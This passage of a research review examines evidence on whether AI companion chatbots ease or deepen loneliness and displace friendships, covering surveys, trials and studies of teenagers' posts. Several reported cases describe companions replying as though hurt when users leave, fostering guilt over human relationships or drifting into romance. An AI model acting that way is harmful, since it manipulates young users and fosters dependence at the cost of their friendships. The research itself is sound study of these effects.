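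Xiao also asked how often people met friends or family face to face, which is a better test because the question doesn't mention AI. Heavier users met people a little less often, but the correlation was only −0.11, so differences in companion use accounted for about 1% of the differences in contact. That link is far weaker than users' own impressions of what AI had replaced would suggest. It also doesn't show whether heavier users began meeting people less often after they started chatting or had always met them less often.

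The study's most suggestive result is that the link between reported displacement and loneliness was about four times as strong among people who strongly defined themselves through their close relationships as among those who did so weakly. Losing time with friends presumably hurts most when friends are central to a person's life. That is usually true of teenagers, but the study included nobody under 18.

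### A year of surveys in four countries

The most informative study to follow the same people over time is Folk and Dunn (2026), *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, published in *Psychological Science*. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the sample as 2,149 adults with an average age of 40. Half lived in the United Kingdom, 28% in the United States and the rest in Canada and Australia. They could take part in four surveys, four months apart.

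Each survey asked how often people had used chatbots for social purposes since the last one. Social purposes included advice on life decisions as well as regular social conversation and companionship, so some of the people who reported social use would not think of themselves as having a companion. Between 26% and 30% reported some social use in each survey, and the average frequency hardly changed over the year.

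Folk and Dunn measured loneliness in two ways, which produced different results. One was a single question about how emotionally isolated from others people had felt over the past four months. The other was a broader and more stable measure of their overall sense of social connection.

| | Emotional isolation (one question) | Social connection (broader measure) |
|---|---|---|
| Did feeling worse predict more social chatbot use four months later? | Yes | Yes |
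| Did more social chatbot use predict feeling worse four months later? | Yes | No |

The result in the top row is firmer because it held on both measures. Lonelier people went on to use chatbots more, so at least part of the loneliness gap in ordinary surveys comes from selection. The case against companions depends on the bottom row, where the evidence is split.

Elizabeth Dunn explained the difference between the two measures' results in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. She regards social connection as part of a person's stable self-image, which she wouldn't expect a chatbot to change, whereas feelings of isolation come and go. On this view, the single question detected a real but subtle effect that the broader measure changes too slowly to show. This is reasonable, since a woman who has had the same three close friends for twenty years won't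 conclude within four months that she has none, even if she has felt cut off lately. It also means that finding no effect on social connection doesn't prove that chatbots have none, since a year may be too short to tell.

The effect on isolation may also not be real. Measures that rely on a single question are imprecise, which can produce this kind of result.

### What a lagged analysis can and cannot establish

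Folk and Dunn's method is a lagged analysis, which uses answers from one survey to predict answers in the next. In its simplest form, the calculation looks like this:

*later loneliness = a × earlier loneliness + b × earlier chatbot use + everything else*

Researchers want to know the number *b*. If it is above zero, then of two people who were equally lonely in January, the heavier chatbot user tended to be lonelier in May. This improves on a single survey because loneliness in May can't have caused chatbot use in January, and because the comparison is between people who started out equally lonely. In the example of the 100 teenagers, researchers would compare lonely users with lonely non-users, find that they fared equally well, and correctly conclude that companions had no effect.

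It reaches that conclusion only if the first survey measured loneliness accurately. Suppose a fifth of the lonely teenagers tick "not lonely" in January, perhaps because they had a good week or were embarrassed. That is 2 of the 10 lonely users and 2 of the 10 lonely non-users. The January survey then records 18 users as not lonely (16 correctly and 2 wrongly) and 66 non-users (64 correctly and 2 wrongly). In May everyone answers accurately, so 2 of the 18 users (11%) appear to have become lonely, compared with 2 of the 66 non-users (3%). Companion use seems to have nearly quadrupled the risk of becoming lonely, although nobody's loneliness has changed.

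This false effect is larger when the measure is less precise, so a link that shows up on a single question and vanishes on a more stable measure could appear even if chatbots had no effect. It could also appear if Dunn is right, and the published results can't settle which explanation is correct. More elaborate lagged analyses can remove the influence of lasting traits such as shyness, but not of things that change during the study.

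Folk and Dunn checked for some changes of that kind by asking about major life events such as moving house, a breakup, a new relationship or becoming a parent. A breakup tended to lower people's sense of connection four months later, but neither it nor the other events led to more chatbot use. That makes it less likely that a personal upheaval explains both the chatbot use and the loneliness. A gradual slide into depression, which has no clear date, could still explain both.

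Surveys every four months for a year will miss an effect that wears off in a week or harm that builds up over five years. Participants also dropped out; 979 completed all four surveys, 466 completed three, and about a third answered only one or two. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution about drawing strong conclusions.

The study is still the best observational evidence that social chatbot use can make adults lonelier. It makes the idea credible enough to test with random assignment, which deals with selection directly. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used random assignment to test a two-week break from AI assistants, and ChatGPT users were slightly less lonely afterwards.

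### Character.AI users a year later

The Stanford group behind the Character.AI survey has also followed users over time. In *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 1,182 adults completed a first survey and 439 completed a second about twelve months later. More than half of the original participants had left the recruitment platform by then. Those who completed both surveys had started with lower well-being and had used chatbots less intensively than those who didn't, and the researchers could only partly correct for this.

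People who engaged heavily with chatbots at the start tended to still do so a year later, and heavy engagement at the later date went with lower well-being. But through this route, someone whose engagement was one standard deviation above average at the start would end up only about 0.03 standard deviations lower in well-being, far too little for anyone to notice. Engagement at the start had no other significant link with well-being a year later.

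The paper's subtitle makes the stronger claim that companionship predicts lower well-being "through lower human interaction". At the second survey, more engaged users spent less time with people in person (coefficients of −0.14 to −0.17), and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. But the researchers measured time with people only in that survey, so the study's most direct evidence on displacement can't show whether chatbots reduced that time or whether people who already spent little time with others turned to chatbots.

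A different result may matter more for teenagers. Adults who used Character.AI intensively at the start of the study used it more for companionship a year later (0.32), even after accounting for how much they initially used it that way. US teenagers most often say they use companions for entertainment or out of curiosity. If they resemble the adults, some will gradually come to use them for companionship without having sought it.

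### What Replika users wrote before and after

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), presented at the computing conference CHI in 2026, used Replika users' Reddit posts and comments rather than questionnaires. The researchers, at Aalto University in Finland, looked for people who mentioned "my Replika" or "my Rep" and took each person's first post or comment in a Replika forum as the starting date. They then compared everything the person had posted in the year before that date with the year after. The analysis covered nearly 2,000 users, according to Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*.

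The researchers compared the Replika users with people who posted in three other kinds of forum: those about ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, those about voice assistants such as Alexa, and general forums about films and cute animals. Within each comparison, they matched people on their earlier posting habits, vocabulary and signs of distress. They then calculated how much each group had changed and subtracted the comparison group's change from the Replika users' change. As an invented example, if lonely-sounding posts rose from 4% to 7% among Replika users and from 4% to 5% among their matches, the estimated effect would be two percentage points. Researchers call this a quasi-experiment because it imitates a trial without assigning people to groups.

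After users began posting about Replika, their language contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thinking than the comparison groups' language did. But they also wrote more about other people and expressed more grief, which Yuan and colleagues count among the more hopeful signs.

The subtraction removes any difference between the groups that stays the same over the two years, such as a gloomy temperament. It can't remove the effect of something that happens to one group around the time it starts using Replika. This is a serious problem here because the researchers also interviewed 18 adult users, who often said they had turned to companions during a period of loneliness, grief or relationship breakdown. A man whose wife leaves him in March might download Replika in April and write sadly on Reddit until Christmas. His posts would get worse after he started using the app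 even if it had helped him, and matching him with someone who wrote similar posts in January wouldn't account for the breakup.

Software also scored the language by its resemblance to posts in forums for lonely or depressed people. It was right about 90% of the time in tests, but it measures how people write, and someone who joins a forum where members talk openly about loneliness may start to do so too without feeling lonelier. The sample's Replika posts date from January 2023 onwards, so some of the distress may have been about the removal of erotic role-play early that year.

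Aalto University quotes Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, as saying that companions make human relationships seem more demanding and that "Over time, people stop reaching out." Her account fits the displacement hypothesis, but it is an interpretation, because Reddit posts don't show whether someone has stopped contacting friends.

### How much of this evidence covers adolescents

Hardly any of this evidence is about minors. The Character.AI studies, the Chinese survey and Folk and Dunn's study covered only adults. The Replika group came from Reddit, where users write under pseudonyms, so it may include some teenagers, but nobody knows how many. Only Gallup's survey definitely includes minors, and it combines those aged 15 to 17 with people up to 22.

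A Danish study by Herbener and Damholdt (2025) examined chatbot use and social connectedness among high-school students. Zhang and colleagues list it among the work that associates companion use with greater loneliness, problematic reliance or less social contact offline. Such an association has the same weakness as the table of 100 teenagers. No published study yet appears to have followed under-18s over time and measured both companion use and loneliness.

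The closest study is Hu (2026), *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, which surveyed 1,200 students at four Chinese colleges three times, about eight weeks apart. Students who felt more supported by AI chatbots in the second survey were less lonely in the third, the opposite of what Folk and Dunn found on their single question. But feeling supported by AI also predicted more anxiety about dealing with people in the following survey, and that anxiety predicted more loneliness. Chatbots could be comforting students in the short run while also making conversations with people seem harder.

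Hu's results differ from Folk and Dunn's partly because Folk and Dunn counted how often people used chatbots socially, whereas Hu asked how supported students felt. A student can use a chatbot every night without feeling supported by it. Hu's study is also a lagged analysis, with the same limitations, and it didn't measure whether students saw less of their friends.

Support from AI was linked to lower loneliness later among the students who felt well supported by family and friends at the start, but the link was not significant among the others. If that pattern holds for younger teenagers, the comfort would go mainly to those who need it least. Among the older adults in Guangzhou, however, the lower loneliness was most marked in those who had little human connection.

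Results from adults could understate the effect on teenagers. A 40-year-old has usually had decades of practice at friendship and may have a partner at home, so a chatbot has less to disrupt than it does for a 14-year-old, who has had much less practice. But adult results could also overstate the effect, because a 14-year-old sees her classmates five days a week.

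## What do experiments show when people are assigned to talk to a chatbot?

Experiments randomly assign people to talk to a chatbot or do something else, which addresses selection, the main weakness of the surveys. But the result still depends on what the comparison group does. Talking to a chatbot may seem better than spending a dull evening alone but worse than chatting with a classmate.

### A classmate, a chatbot or a diary

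The closest test of substitution comes from the University of British Columbia (UBC), where the psychology researcher Ruo-Ning Li and her colleagues recruited 296 first-semester students. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes how the researchers randomly assigned each student one of three daily tasks for two weeks: texting a fellow first-year they didn't know, chatting with an AI "friend" called Sam, or writing one sentence about their day. All of them completed the UCLA Loneliness Scale, a standard questionnaire on feelings such as being left out, before the study and on day 15. Li (2025) reports in her thesis on the study, *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, that the team registered its plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering result afterwards.

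The researchers tried to make Sam an ideal friend. In *Who Reduces Loneliness Better — an AI Chatbot or a Peer?*, Li told Hepburn that they gave it habits that research associates with supportive friends. Sam acknowledged what students felt, encouraged them to enjoy good news and asked follow-up questions. It could also recall earlier conversations, such as a student's mention of a barbecue three days before. It used emojis and chatted with students on Discord, an app popular with first-years. *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, from 404 Media, reports that Sam ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model that newer ones have long since overtaken.

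Loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a classmate, and by about 2% among both those who texted the chatbot, Sam, and those who kept a diary. On the full 20-question version of the scale, which runs from 20 to 80, a 9% drop would take a student from 40 to about 36. That is a modest change, but it took only eight to ten messages a day. Students wrote to Sam about as often, but it reduced loneliness no more than the diary did.

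Students did report less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after writing in the diary. After the two weeks, the researchers left the chat rooms open for another week. Hepburn reports that a third of the human pairs continued, compared with 14% of Sam's users and 3% of the diary writers.

The team had an AI model rate about 2,000 daily conversations. Sam scored higher on empathy than the human partners, so a lack of empathy doesn't explain its failure. The students, however, showed less empathy towards Sam than towards each other. Li suspects that people feel they matter partly because they can support someone else, and Sam never needed support. She also points out that a classmate knows other people and can introduce the student to them. Both ideas are plausible, but the trial didn't test either one separately.

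In *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, Petrova (2026) notes that the human pairs met briefly in the laboratory before texting, which gave them an advantage over Sam. Most of the students also weren't very lonely at the start. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, told UBC that AI companions could still be valuable to more isolated people, since university students have plenty of chances to meet others.

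The result means that what a student loses by talking to a chatbot depends on what the chatbot replaces. Students who message Sam instead of a classmate miss a real benefit, while those who message Sam instead of keeping a diary seem to lose nothing. The researchers caution that the study doesn't show chatbots making anyone lonelier.

Two other trials fit this pattern. In a randomised study of 297 people, which Proctor, Birmingham and colleagues (2026) presented as a conference poster, talking to a person reduced loneliness more than talking to a chatbot did. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared 21 days of using a companion with 21 days of word games and found no effect on loneliness or social health.

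### A month of daily conversations with ChatGPT

The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a larger trial, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). In it, 981 adults talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days and exchanged more than 300,000 messages. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine combinations of three ways of talking and three kinds of topic. Each person used text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and talked about anything they liked, a set personal topic such as what they were most grateful for, or an impersonal one such as how historical events shaped technology.

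The conditions had no significant effect on loneliness, contact with people, emotional dependence or problematic use. An earlier version of the paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, reported small advantages for voice, which press coverage still repeats. Those advantages appeared when the researchers compared people who spent equal time with the chatbot. But voice users tended to spend longer, about six minutes a day with the expressive voice compared with just over four for text. Because the assigned condition affected time spent, adjusting for time can reintroduce the selection bias that random assignment is meant to prevent, so the later finding of no significant effect is more reliable.

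In the trial's best-known finding, participants who used the chatbot more, whatever their assigned condition, ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. But participants chose how much to use it, so this finding doesn't come from random assignment. Heavy use may have caused these outcomes, or people whose month was going badly may have turned to ChatGPT more often.

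The null result isn't very reassuring either. Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial couldn't detect an effect common to all nine conditions. Across the whole sample, both loneliness and socialising fell slightly during the month, which Fang and colleagues say could reflect holidays or the season. Participants also used ChatGPT for an average of only 5.3 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over the month, which a keen user of a companion app could spend in a weekend.

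Using the same trial, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, did find a change in whom people would choose to talk to about personal issues. Participants answered separately about humans and AI, so they could choose both. Among people assigned to personal topics, the share who would choose a human fell from 83% to 72%, and the share who would choose AI rose from 32% to 43%. Among those assigned to impersonal topics, neither share changed by more than two percentage points.

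Topics were assigned at random, so the personal conversations probably caused the shift. This is some of the most direct experimental evidence of displacement, which includes losing the wish for human company. But Fang and colleagues found no matching drop in how much people in the personal conditions socialised. Participants may have changed their answers without changing their habits, or their habits may take more than a month to change.

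Shi and colleagues also ran two shorter experiments. People first said whether they would rather tell an AI or a human stranger about a recent emotional experience. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a five-minute text conversation with one or the other. Of those who talked to the AI, 70% wanted an AI the next time, compared with 46% of those who talked to a person. The shift towards AI appeared even among people who had originally preferred a human.

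Participants who talked to a stranger also found the stranger much less judgmental than they had expected. The difference was about one standard deviation, a measure of how much scores typically vary, and psychologists consider a difference of that size large. Many young people say they prefer chatbots because a chatbot won't judge them. If they overestimate how harshly people will judge them, time spent with a chatbot instead of people is a missed chance to find that out. However, participants who had asked for a human received less emotional support than they had expected.

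### A French trial that found harm

Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked French adults to hold at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. Unlike the earlier MIT and OpenAI study, this trial had a control group that carried on as usual. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports a sample of 12,365 people, split evenly between the groups.

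People in the chatbot group enjoyed their conversations. But compared with the control group, they became lonelier and less satisfied with life, and reported more depressed feelings. They also ate more dinners alone and spent less time in person with friends and family. This is the only trial discussed here that links chatbot conversations to a fall in human contact, the central claim of the displacement hypothesis.

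These effects may be small. According to *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), the trial's registration, the researchers planned a sample big enough to detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations, far less than one person would notice. By the same kind of calculation, UBC's groups of about 100 students were large enough to reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 or more. So the French result doesn't contradict Li's, because Sam could have made students very slightly lonelier without the UBC team detecting it.

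The cause of the harm is also unclear. The control group didn't have to reflect on personal matters every day, and Louis Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that AI conversations may sometimes prolong brooding or reinforce a grievance. If so, writing about one's troubles in a diary for a month might have had a similar effect. Participants knew which group they were in and reported their own outcomes, and the researchers never saw the conversations. Even so, the two-week break from AI assistants described in the previous section had a result in the same direction, as ChatGPT users were slightly less lonely after stopping. One experiment added AI use and the other removed it, so a quirk of either design is less likely to explain both results.

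### The trials that found relief

The best-known evidence that chatbots can relieve loneliness comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024). In one of its experiments, as described by Knowledge at Wharton, people talked for 15 minutes to one of several versions of a chatbot. A deliberately useless version had no effect on loneliness, and one that was helpful but not empathetic had a small effect. A version that was helpful, empathetic and upbeat had the largest effect, relieving loneliness about as much as talking to another person. Distraction alone can't explain the difference, because people given the useless version also spent the time typing to a chatbot.

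The researchers then asked people to talk to the empathetic chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week and found the same relief. One participant described the chatbot's responses as perfect.

In *Can Chatbots Ever Provide More Social Connection Than Humans?*, Folk, Yu and Dunn came to a similar conclusion about single conversations. In two experiments, 801 people shared good news with a partner they believed was either a chatbot or a human. How they felt afterwards depended on how supportive the replies were, not on whether they thought a human had written them. Dunn and Folk also worked on the UBC trial, so the contrast between the two sets of results is hard to attribute to researchers wanting to prove that chatbots don't work.

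The strongest claim of lasting benefit comes from a Chinese trial by Xinyuan Lu and Wan Guo. Hedrih (2025), in *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds*, reports that they randomly assigned 120 severely lonely college students either to use Replika or to have access to counselling, mental health events and extra attention from teachers. The Replika group was less lonely after one, three and five months. It was also less socially anxious and more confident in dealing with people.

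This result deserves more weight than its size alone would suggest, because the trial lasted months and its participants had a serious problem. Improvement that would have happened anyway can't explain the result, since the control group would have improved too. But the students followed a detailed plan that included regularly sharing their emotional state and completing psychological assessments, so the trial tested a structured programme built around Replika, not the way a teenager would use it at home. The students also rated their own loneliness and probably knew which treatment the researchers hoped would work, which could have biased their scores. An offer of counselling is also a weak comparison if few students take it up.

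| Trial | People | Length | Comparison | Loneliness with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | Adults | 15 minutes | Less caring chatbots, or a person | Lower, about as much as with a person |
| Li | 296 new students | 2 weeks | A classmate, or a diary | Same as with the diary |
| *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* | Companion or word-game group | 3 weeks | Word games | No effect |
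| Fang and colleagues | 981 adults | 4 weeks | Other ways of using ChatGPT | No difference between conditions |
| Fréget and colleagues | 12,365 adults | 4 weeks | Life as usual | Higher |
| Lu and Guo, in Hedrih | 120 very lonely students | 5 months | Counselling and school activities | Lower |

Trial length alone doesn't explain the pattern, since the longest trial is one of the two with favourable results. Its participants were also the loneliest, so companions might help very lonely people and do nothing for others. Research on older people, another group with many isolated members, can't yet settle this. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* pooled three trials with a total of 190 participants. The average result favoured the AI systems, but the margin of error was so wide that it included both a very large benefit and a very large harm.

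### Relief tonight, no change by the end of the month

The short and long studies mostly agree once you account for when they ask about loneliness. Suppose a girl rates her loneliness at 6 out of 10 every evening, talks to a chatbot, and then rates it at 4. By the next evening it's back to 6. Researchers who ask her before and after each chat will find relief every day, while those who ask only at the start and end of a fortnight will find none. Both findings are correct, but the daily improvements can't be added up to predict that she will be far less lonely by the end.

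Her loneliness returns because the conversation distracted her from what was missing in her relationships but didn't change them. Li calls chatbots a "digital painkiller." When Osmonbekov asked about research on chatbots, Nicholas Epley, a behavioural scientist at the University of Chicago who studies social connection, similarly said that these conversations don't give people the sense of being known by another person, and so create no meaningful connection.

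Single-session comparisons with a stranger also miss much of what people can offer. A stranger who will be gone after 15 minutes can provide a pleasant conversation, which chatbots are good at too, but can't become a friend. In the UBC trial, the strangers had two weeks and lived on the same campus, and Petrova reports that a third of the students in the human group swapped contact details.

Trials may also underestimate companions' good and bad effects because the participants didn't choose them. Shi and colleagues found that people rated an AI's support above a human's only if they had asked for an AI, although the AI's replies were equally empathetic whether or not they had. Teenagers who use companions have nearly always chosen to. They have also often known their character for months, whereas Sam was new to every participant. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues,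 2025), 110 companion users talked to an unfamiliar chatbot once a week, and they didn't begin to see it much as they saw their own companion until the third week. If attachment takes that long to form, a two-week trial could end before the benefits or harms appear.

### What the trials haven't measured

The trials described here studied adults and university students. None followed minors through months of companion use to measure the effect on their friendships. The question is largely open for adults too. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a research review, concludes that studies have documented displacement in some groups but have not yet established how much of it chatbots cause across the population.

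Most trials measured loneliness, which could fall because a teenager has made a friend or because he has stopped wanting one. Fréget and colleagues counted dinners eaten alone, which is closer to measuring friendship, but a teenager who lives with his parents may eat with them every night and still have stopped seeing his friends.

A direct test on teenagers would be ethically difficult, since few review boards or parents would let researchers assign 14-year-olds to a chatbot companion for a year to see whether their friendships suffer. Researchers could instead recruit teenagers who already use one and randomly ask half of them to cut down. They could ask the users' classmates to name their friends before and after, and record whether pairs who fell out made up again. Classmates' answers wouldn't depend on how a user felt about her chatbot, and they could reveal that a friendship had become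 one-sided before she noticed.

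## What do teenagers and parents say companions do to friendships?

Without long experiments on minors, the closest view of adolescents' friendships comes from what young people write to each other about companions. Several research teams have collected these posts, mostly from Reddit. The posts can describe experiences that survey designers might not think to ask about, such as feeling guilty towards a chatbot for having a crush on a classmate. They can also give the order of events, as the writer remembers it, but they can't show how common these experiences are.

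### How the Drexel researchers chose their posts

In September 2026, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi at Drexel University released *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, a study of teenagers' overreliance on companions. They started with 895,600 posts from 260 forums where people discuss AI and used a keyword search to narrow these to 9,884. A language model judged that people aged 13 to 17 had probably written 6,511 of them. After discarding duplicates, deleted posts and very short ones, the researchers had the model pick out relevant passages and kept only those that matched the original text exactly. That left 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts, which they sorted into themes with the help of software that groups similar passages.

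The writers' ages are uncertain because the model judged them only from the text. It treated a stated age as strong evidence, and mentions of parents, teachers or exams as supporting evidence. It could easily mistake a 19-year-old student who lives at home for a younger teenager. In a test on 1,000 posts, about 95% of the model's teenage labels were judged correct, but nobody had verified the writers' ages, so that judgement could only have come from another reading of the same text.

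The search also favoured posts about problems. Posts scored extra points if they combined attachment with distress, for example, and the researchers told the model to prioritise passages about dependence, loneliness and the replacement of human support. People with a problem are also more likely to post. Suppose 1,000 teenagers use a companion and it damages the friendships of 20. If 15 of those 20 write a post about it, and only 5 of the other 980 post anything, three-quarters of the posts will describe damaged friendships, even though only 2% of users had that experience.

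### Comfort, practice and difficulty stopping

The Drexel researchers paraphrased the posts they reported, to protect the people who wrote them. One person described a chatbot as a therapist, friend and partner that never asked for anything in return. Another liked getting support at once, without waiting for permission or an appointment. A third said the chatbot provided most of what they wanted, and real people now struggled to meet their expectations. This is the change that Ha and her co-authors fear, and there is little other evidence for it. The post shows that one person has recognised it in themselves, but not that it happens often.

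Some writers used a companion to prepare for dealing with people. One practised romantic conversations and then found the confidence to tell a boy they liked him. Another tried out different pronouns in a chat because it felt less awkward than doing so with a person. For others, the chatbot replaced people. One used it almost every day while giving up sleep, schoolwork and contact with others.

An earlier Drexel study, *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2025), analysed 318 posts from a Character.AI forum by writers who appeared to be 13 to 17. In 24 of the posts (7.6%), the writer described losing relationships or becoming more isolated. One writer had stopped answering the friend who introduced them to the app, and still regretted it. Another felt empty when trying to quit and had come to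 like talking to bots more than to people.

The researchers searched for words such as "addict" and "unhealthy", so the 7.6% is a share of posts about overuse, not of users. It is still lower than one might expect. These teenagers wrote more often about frustration with themselves (19%) and attachment to a character (14%) than about lost friends. Some may have lost friends without mentioning it.

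Stopping was often hard. Fifteen posts described quitting and then going back, and one writer reinstalled the app whenever they felt low. Namvarpour and colleagues sorted such accounts by the standard signs of behavioural addiction, such as withdrawal and relapse. But a teenager who misses a character after deleting an app isn't necessarily ill, and the researchers acknowledge that their approach may oversimplify the emotions involved.

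In 18 posts, the writers used the app less after their social lives improved. One teenager lost the urge to chat after spending more time with friends, and another saw no reason to role-play with a bot after getting a boyfriend. These accounts fit the compensation hypothesis, as do the 24 posts that gave loneliness as a reason for using the app. The case of the neglected friend fits the displacement hypothesis instead.

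### Guilt towards something they knew was software

Some users had strong feelings about companions they knew were artificial. One writer in the 2026 Drexel study felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, "even though I knew it was not real". Another reported that a character responded as though upset when they told it they would be away for a while. After an update changed a companion's personality, its user said for them the character was dead.

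This kind of grief is understandable, since people cry at films they know to be fiction. The guilt is more worrying because it could harm friendships in a way that the four routes described earlier don't cover. A teenager who has time for friends and isn't afraid of difficult conversations might still hold back from another person out of loyalty to a chatbot.

Namvarpour and colleagues explain these reactions by "perceived reciprocity", the impression that the companion is taking part in the relationship too. They identify three sources of it:

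- **Responsive replies.** The companion answers what this user has just said, in words that seem to fit the situation.
- **A shared history.** Saved details and repeated conversations make today's chat feel like part of something longer.
- **An apparent personality.** A stable name, tone and set of preferences make it seem that there is someone there.

The girl with the chemistry test encountered all three. The question on Thursday drew on a shared history, the teasing tone suggested a personality, and the next reply responded to whatever she said about the exam. If she mentions that she is going out with a friend and gets a hurt-sounding reply, she may feel that she has let someone down. She can feel this without believing that the software has feelings, because the situation resembles one in which she would owe a friend some consideration.

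Older media offered some of these features but seldom all of them. A character in a novel can have a rich personality but can't answer a reader. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, could answer but kept no lasting history with its user. Some companion users work hard to preserve their history with a character, reminding it of past events or copying old conversations into a new account. One user thought a character rebuilt on another service wouldn't feel like the same companion.

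The idea explains well how users can feel guilt without holding a mistaken belief, and the researchers base their design proposals on it. But they present it as a way to analyse these relationships and haven't shown that it causes attachment. The posts they studied came mostly from people with strong feelings about a companion, so they had no comparison group of users who had the same features but felt little. An experiment that switched off memory for half of a companion's users would be a better test.

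### What parents notice

*What Parents Can See* (Berkane, Bischops and colleagues, September 2026) compared 1,489 posts about young people's use of companions from two forums for teenagers with 139 from six parenting forums. A language model sorted the posts into categories after the researchers had checked its classifications against their own.

| Subject of the post | Teenager forums | Parenting forums |
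|---|---|---|
| AI replacing human contact | 8.8% | 9.4% |
| Attachment or dependence | 18.9% | 15.8% |
| Sexual or other age-inappropriate content as a risk | 6.4% | 46.8% |
| Emotional support as a benefit | 27.1% | 5.0% |
| Using AI as a friend | 3.9% | 9.4% |
| Practising social skills | 0.5% | 3.6% |

Parents and teenagers each raised displacement in about 9% of posts, but they often meant different things by it. Parents mainly feared that their children would stop talking to *them*. One asked why a child would bring anything to a parent who might refuse when a companion never will. Teenagers described a wider range of losses, including contact with friends, parents and romantic partners. One confided only in ChatGPT and told parents and friends nothing. Another, in a rare account from someone being displaced, felt that they were competing with Character.AI for their girlfriend's attention.

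The similar percentages are weaker evidence than they seem because only 13 parents' posts mentioned displacement. Five more or fewer would have changed the parents' figure by more than three percentage points. The model and the human coders also agreed only moderately on which posts belonged in this category.

Berkane and colleagues argue that parents write about what they can see. Parents can notice hours of chatting at night, and explicit messages stand out when they read the log. A conversation about a quarrel with a friend is easier to miss, which would explain why parents so rarely mention emotional support. Such a conversation might replace talking to the friend or prepare the teenager for it, and a parent is unlikely to know which. A simpler explanation for part of the gap is that parents often turn to these forums after an alarming discovery, so sexual content would feature heavily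 even if they saw everything else. Some parents were also writing about much younger children.

Interviews suggest that parents may miss a gradual loss of friends even when they read the chats. In *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, Yu, Mohi and colleagues (2025) showed extracts from young people's real Character.AI conversations to eight parents and 13 people with a background in developmental psychology. Parents tended to react to single events, such as a mention of suicide or flirting, while the experts looked for patterns over time, such as sustained dependence. A friendship can fade over a school term without any single message looking alarming.

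Parents and experts thought companions might help young people rehearse real relationships, but only eight of the 1,489 posts from teenagers' forums mentioned practising social skills. One of the eight came from a teenager who felt less nervous in person after rehearsing small talk and flirting.

### Teenagers who want a cast of characters

Other researchers think "companionship" is the wrong word for much of what teenagers do with AI companions. For *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*, Blake, Carter and Velloso (2026) spent eight months observing Character.AI's official Discord community, before the company closed open-ended chat to minors. Half of the 4,172 people whose introductions they analysed gave an age between 13 and 17, and 59% of the under-18s had created a character of their own.

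The researchers then studied 148 posts by under-18s more closely. These teenagers mostly moved between characters as their moods and tastes changed, and one said their favourite was whoever was in the latest show they were watching. A 14-year-old who loved theatre invented a troupe of travelling actors. Another teenager developed a three-book story about a cursed spirit. Several wanted an adventure or a friend and complained that characters kept turning romantic.

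Blake and colleagues identified seven types of character. The "Soother", which offers comfort, is closest to the usual idea of a companion. The "Narrator" runs a story with many parts, the "Trickster" is for taboo jokes and mischief, the "Icon" is a celebrity or fictional figure, and the "Dark Soul" is troubled or cruel. The "Mirror" is a version of the user, and the "Proxy" stands in for someone the user knows.

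Proxies have the most direct connection with friendship. One 14-year-old created "fake friends", a trio who leave the user out. The post doesn't make clear whether this was a way of thinking through a painful experience or of going over it again and again. A 17-year-old boy said that a friend had made a bot of herself and wanted him to chat with it. That chatbot gave two friends something to share, which is closer to stimulation than to displacement. Even a Soother could encourage contact with other people. One teenager reported that a character had comforted them and told them to talk to their friend at school.

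In *How do teens really use AI companions?*, an article for general readers, Blake, Velloso and Carter write that companionship makes up "a surprisingly small share" of young people's reasons for using AI. They cite a Pew survey in which 57% of US teenagers used chatbots to find information and 12% for emotional support or advice. This fairly corrects headlines about a generation of chatbot friendships, but the figures cover AI of every kind, so they don't show what teenagers do on companion apps.

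Creative use may also harm friendships. A teenager who spends every evening writing stories with a character has as little time for friends as one who spends every evening confiding in it. The purpose can also change. The earlier Drexel study found 13 posts in which use began casually and became more serious, similar to the drift towards companionship among adult Character.AI users.

The Discord posts probably make companion use look more playful than it is, much as the Drexel search makes it look more troubled. The posts came from channels for feedback, feature requests and stories about characters, where people naturally discuss what they are making. Romantic characters were popular on the app but hardly came up in the posts, and the researchers suspect that privacy concerns or stigma may have kept some teenagers from discussing them.

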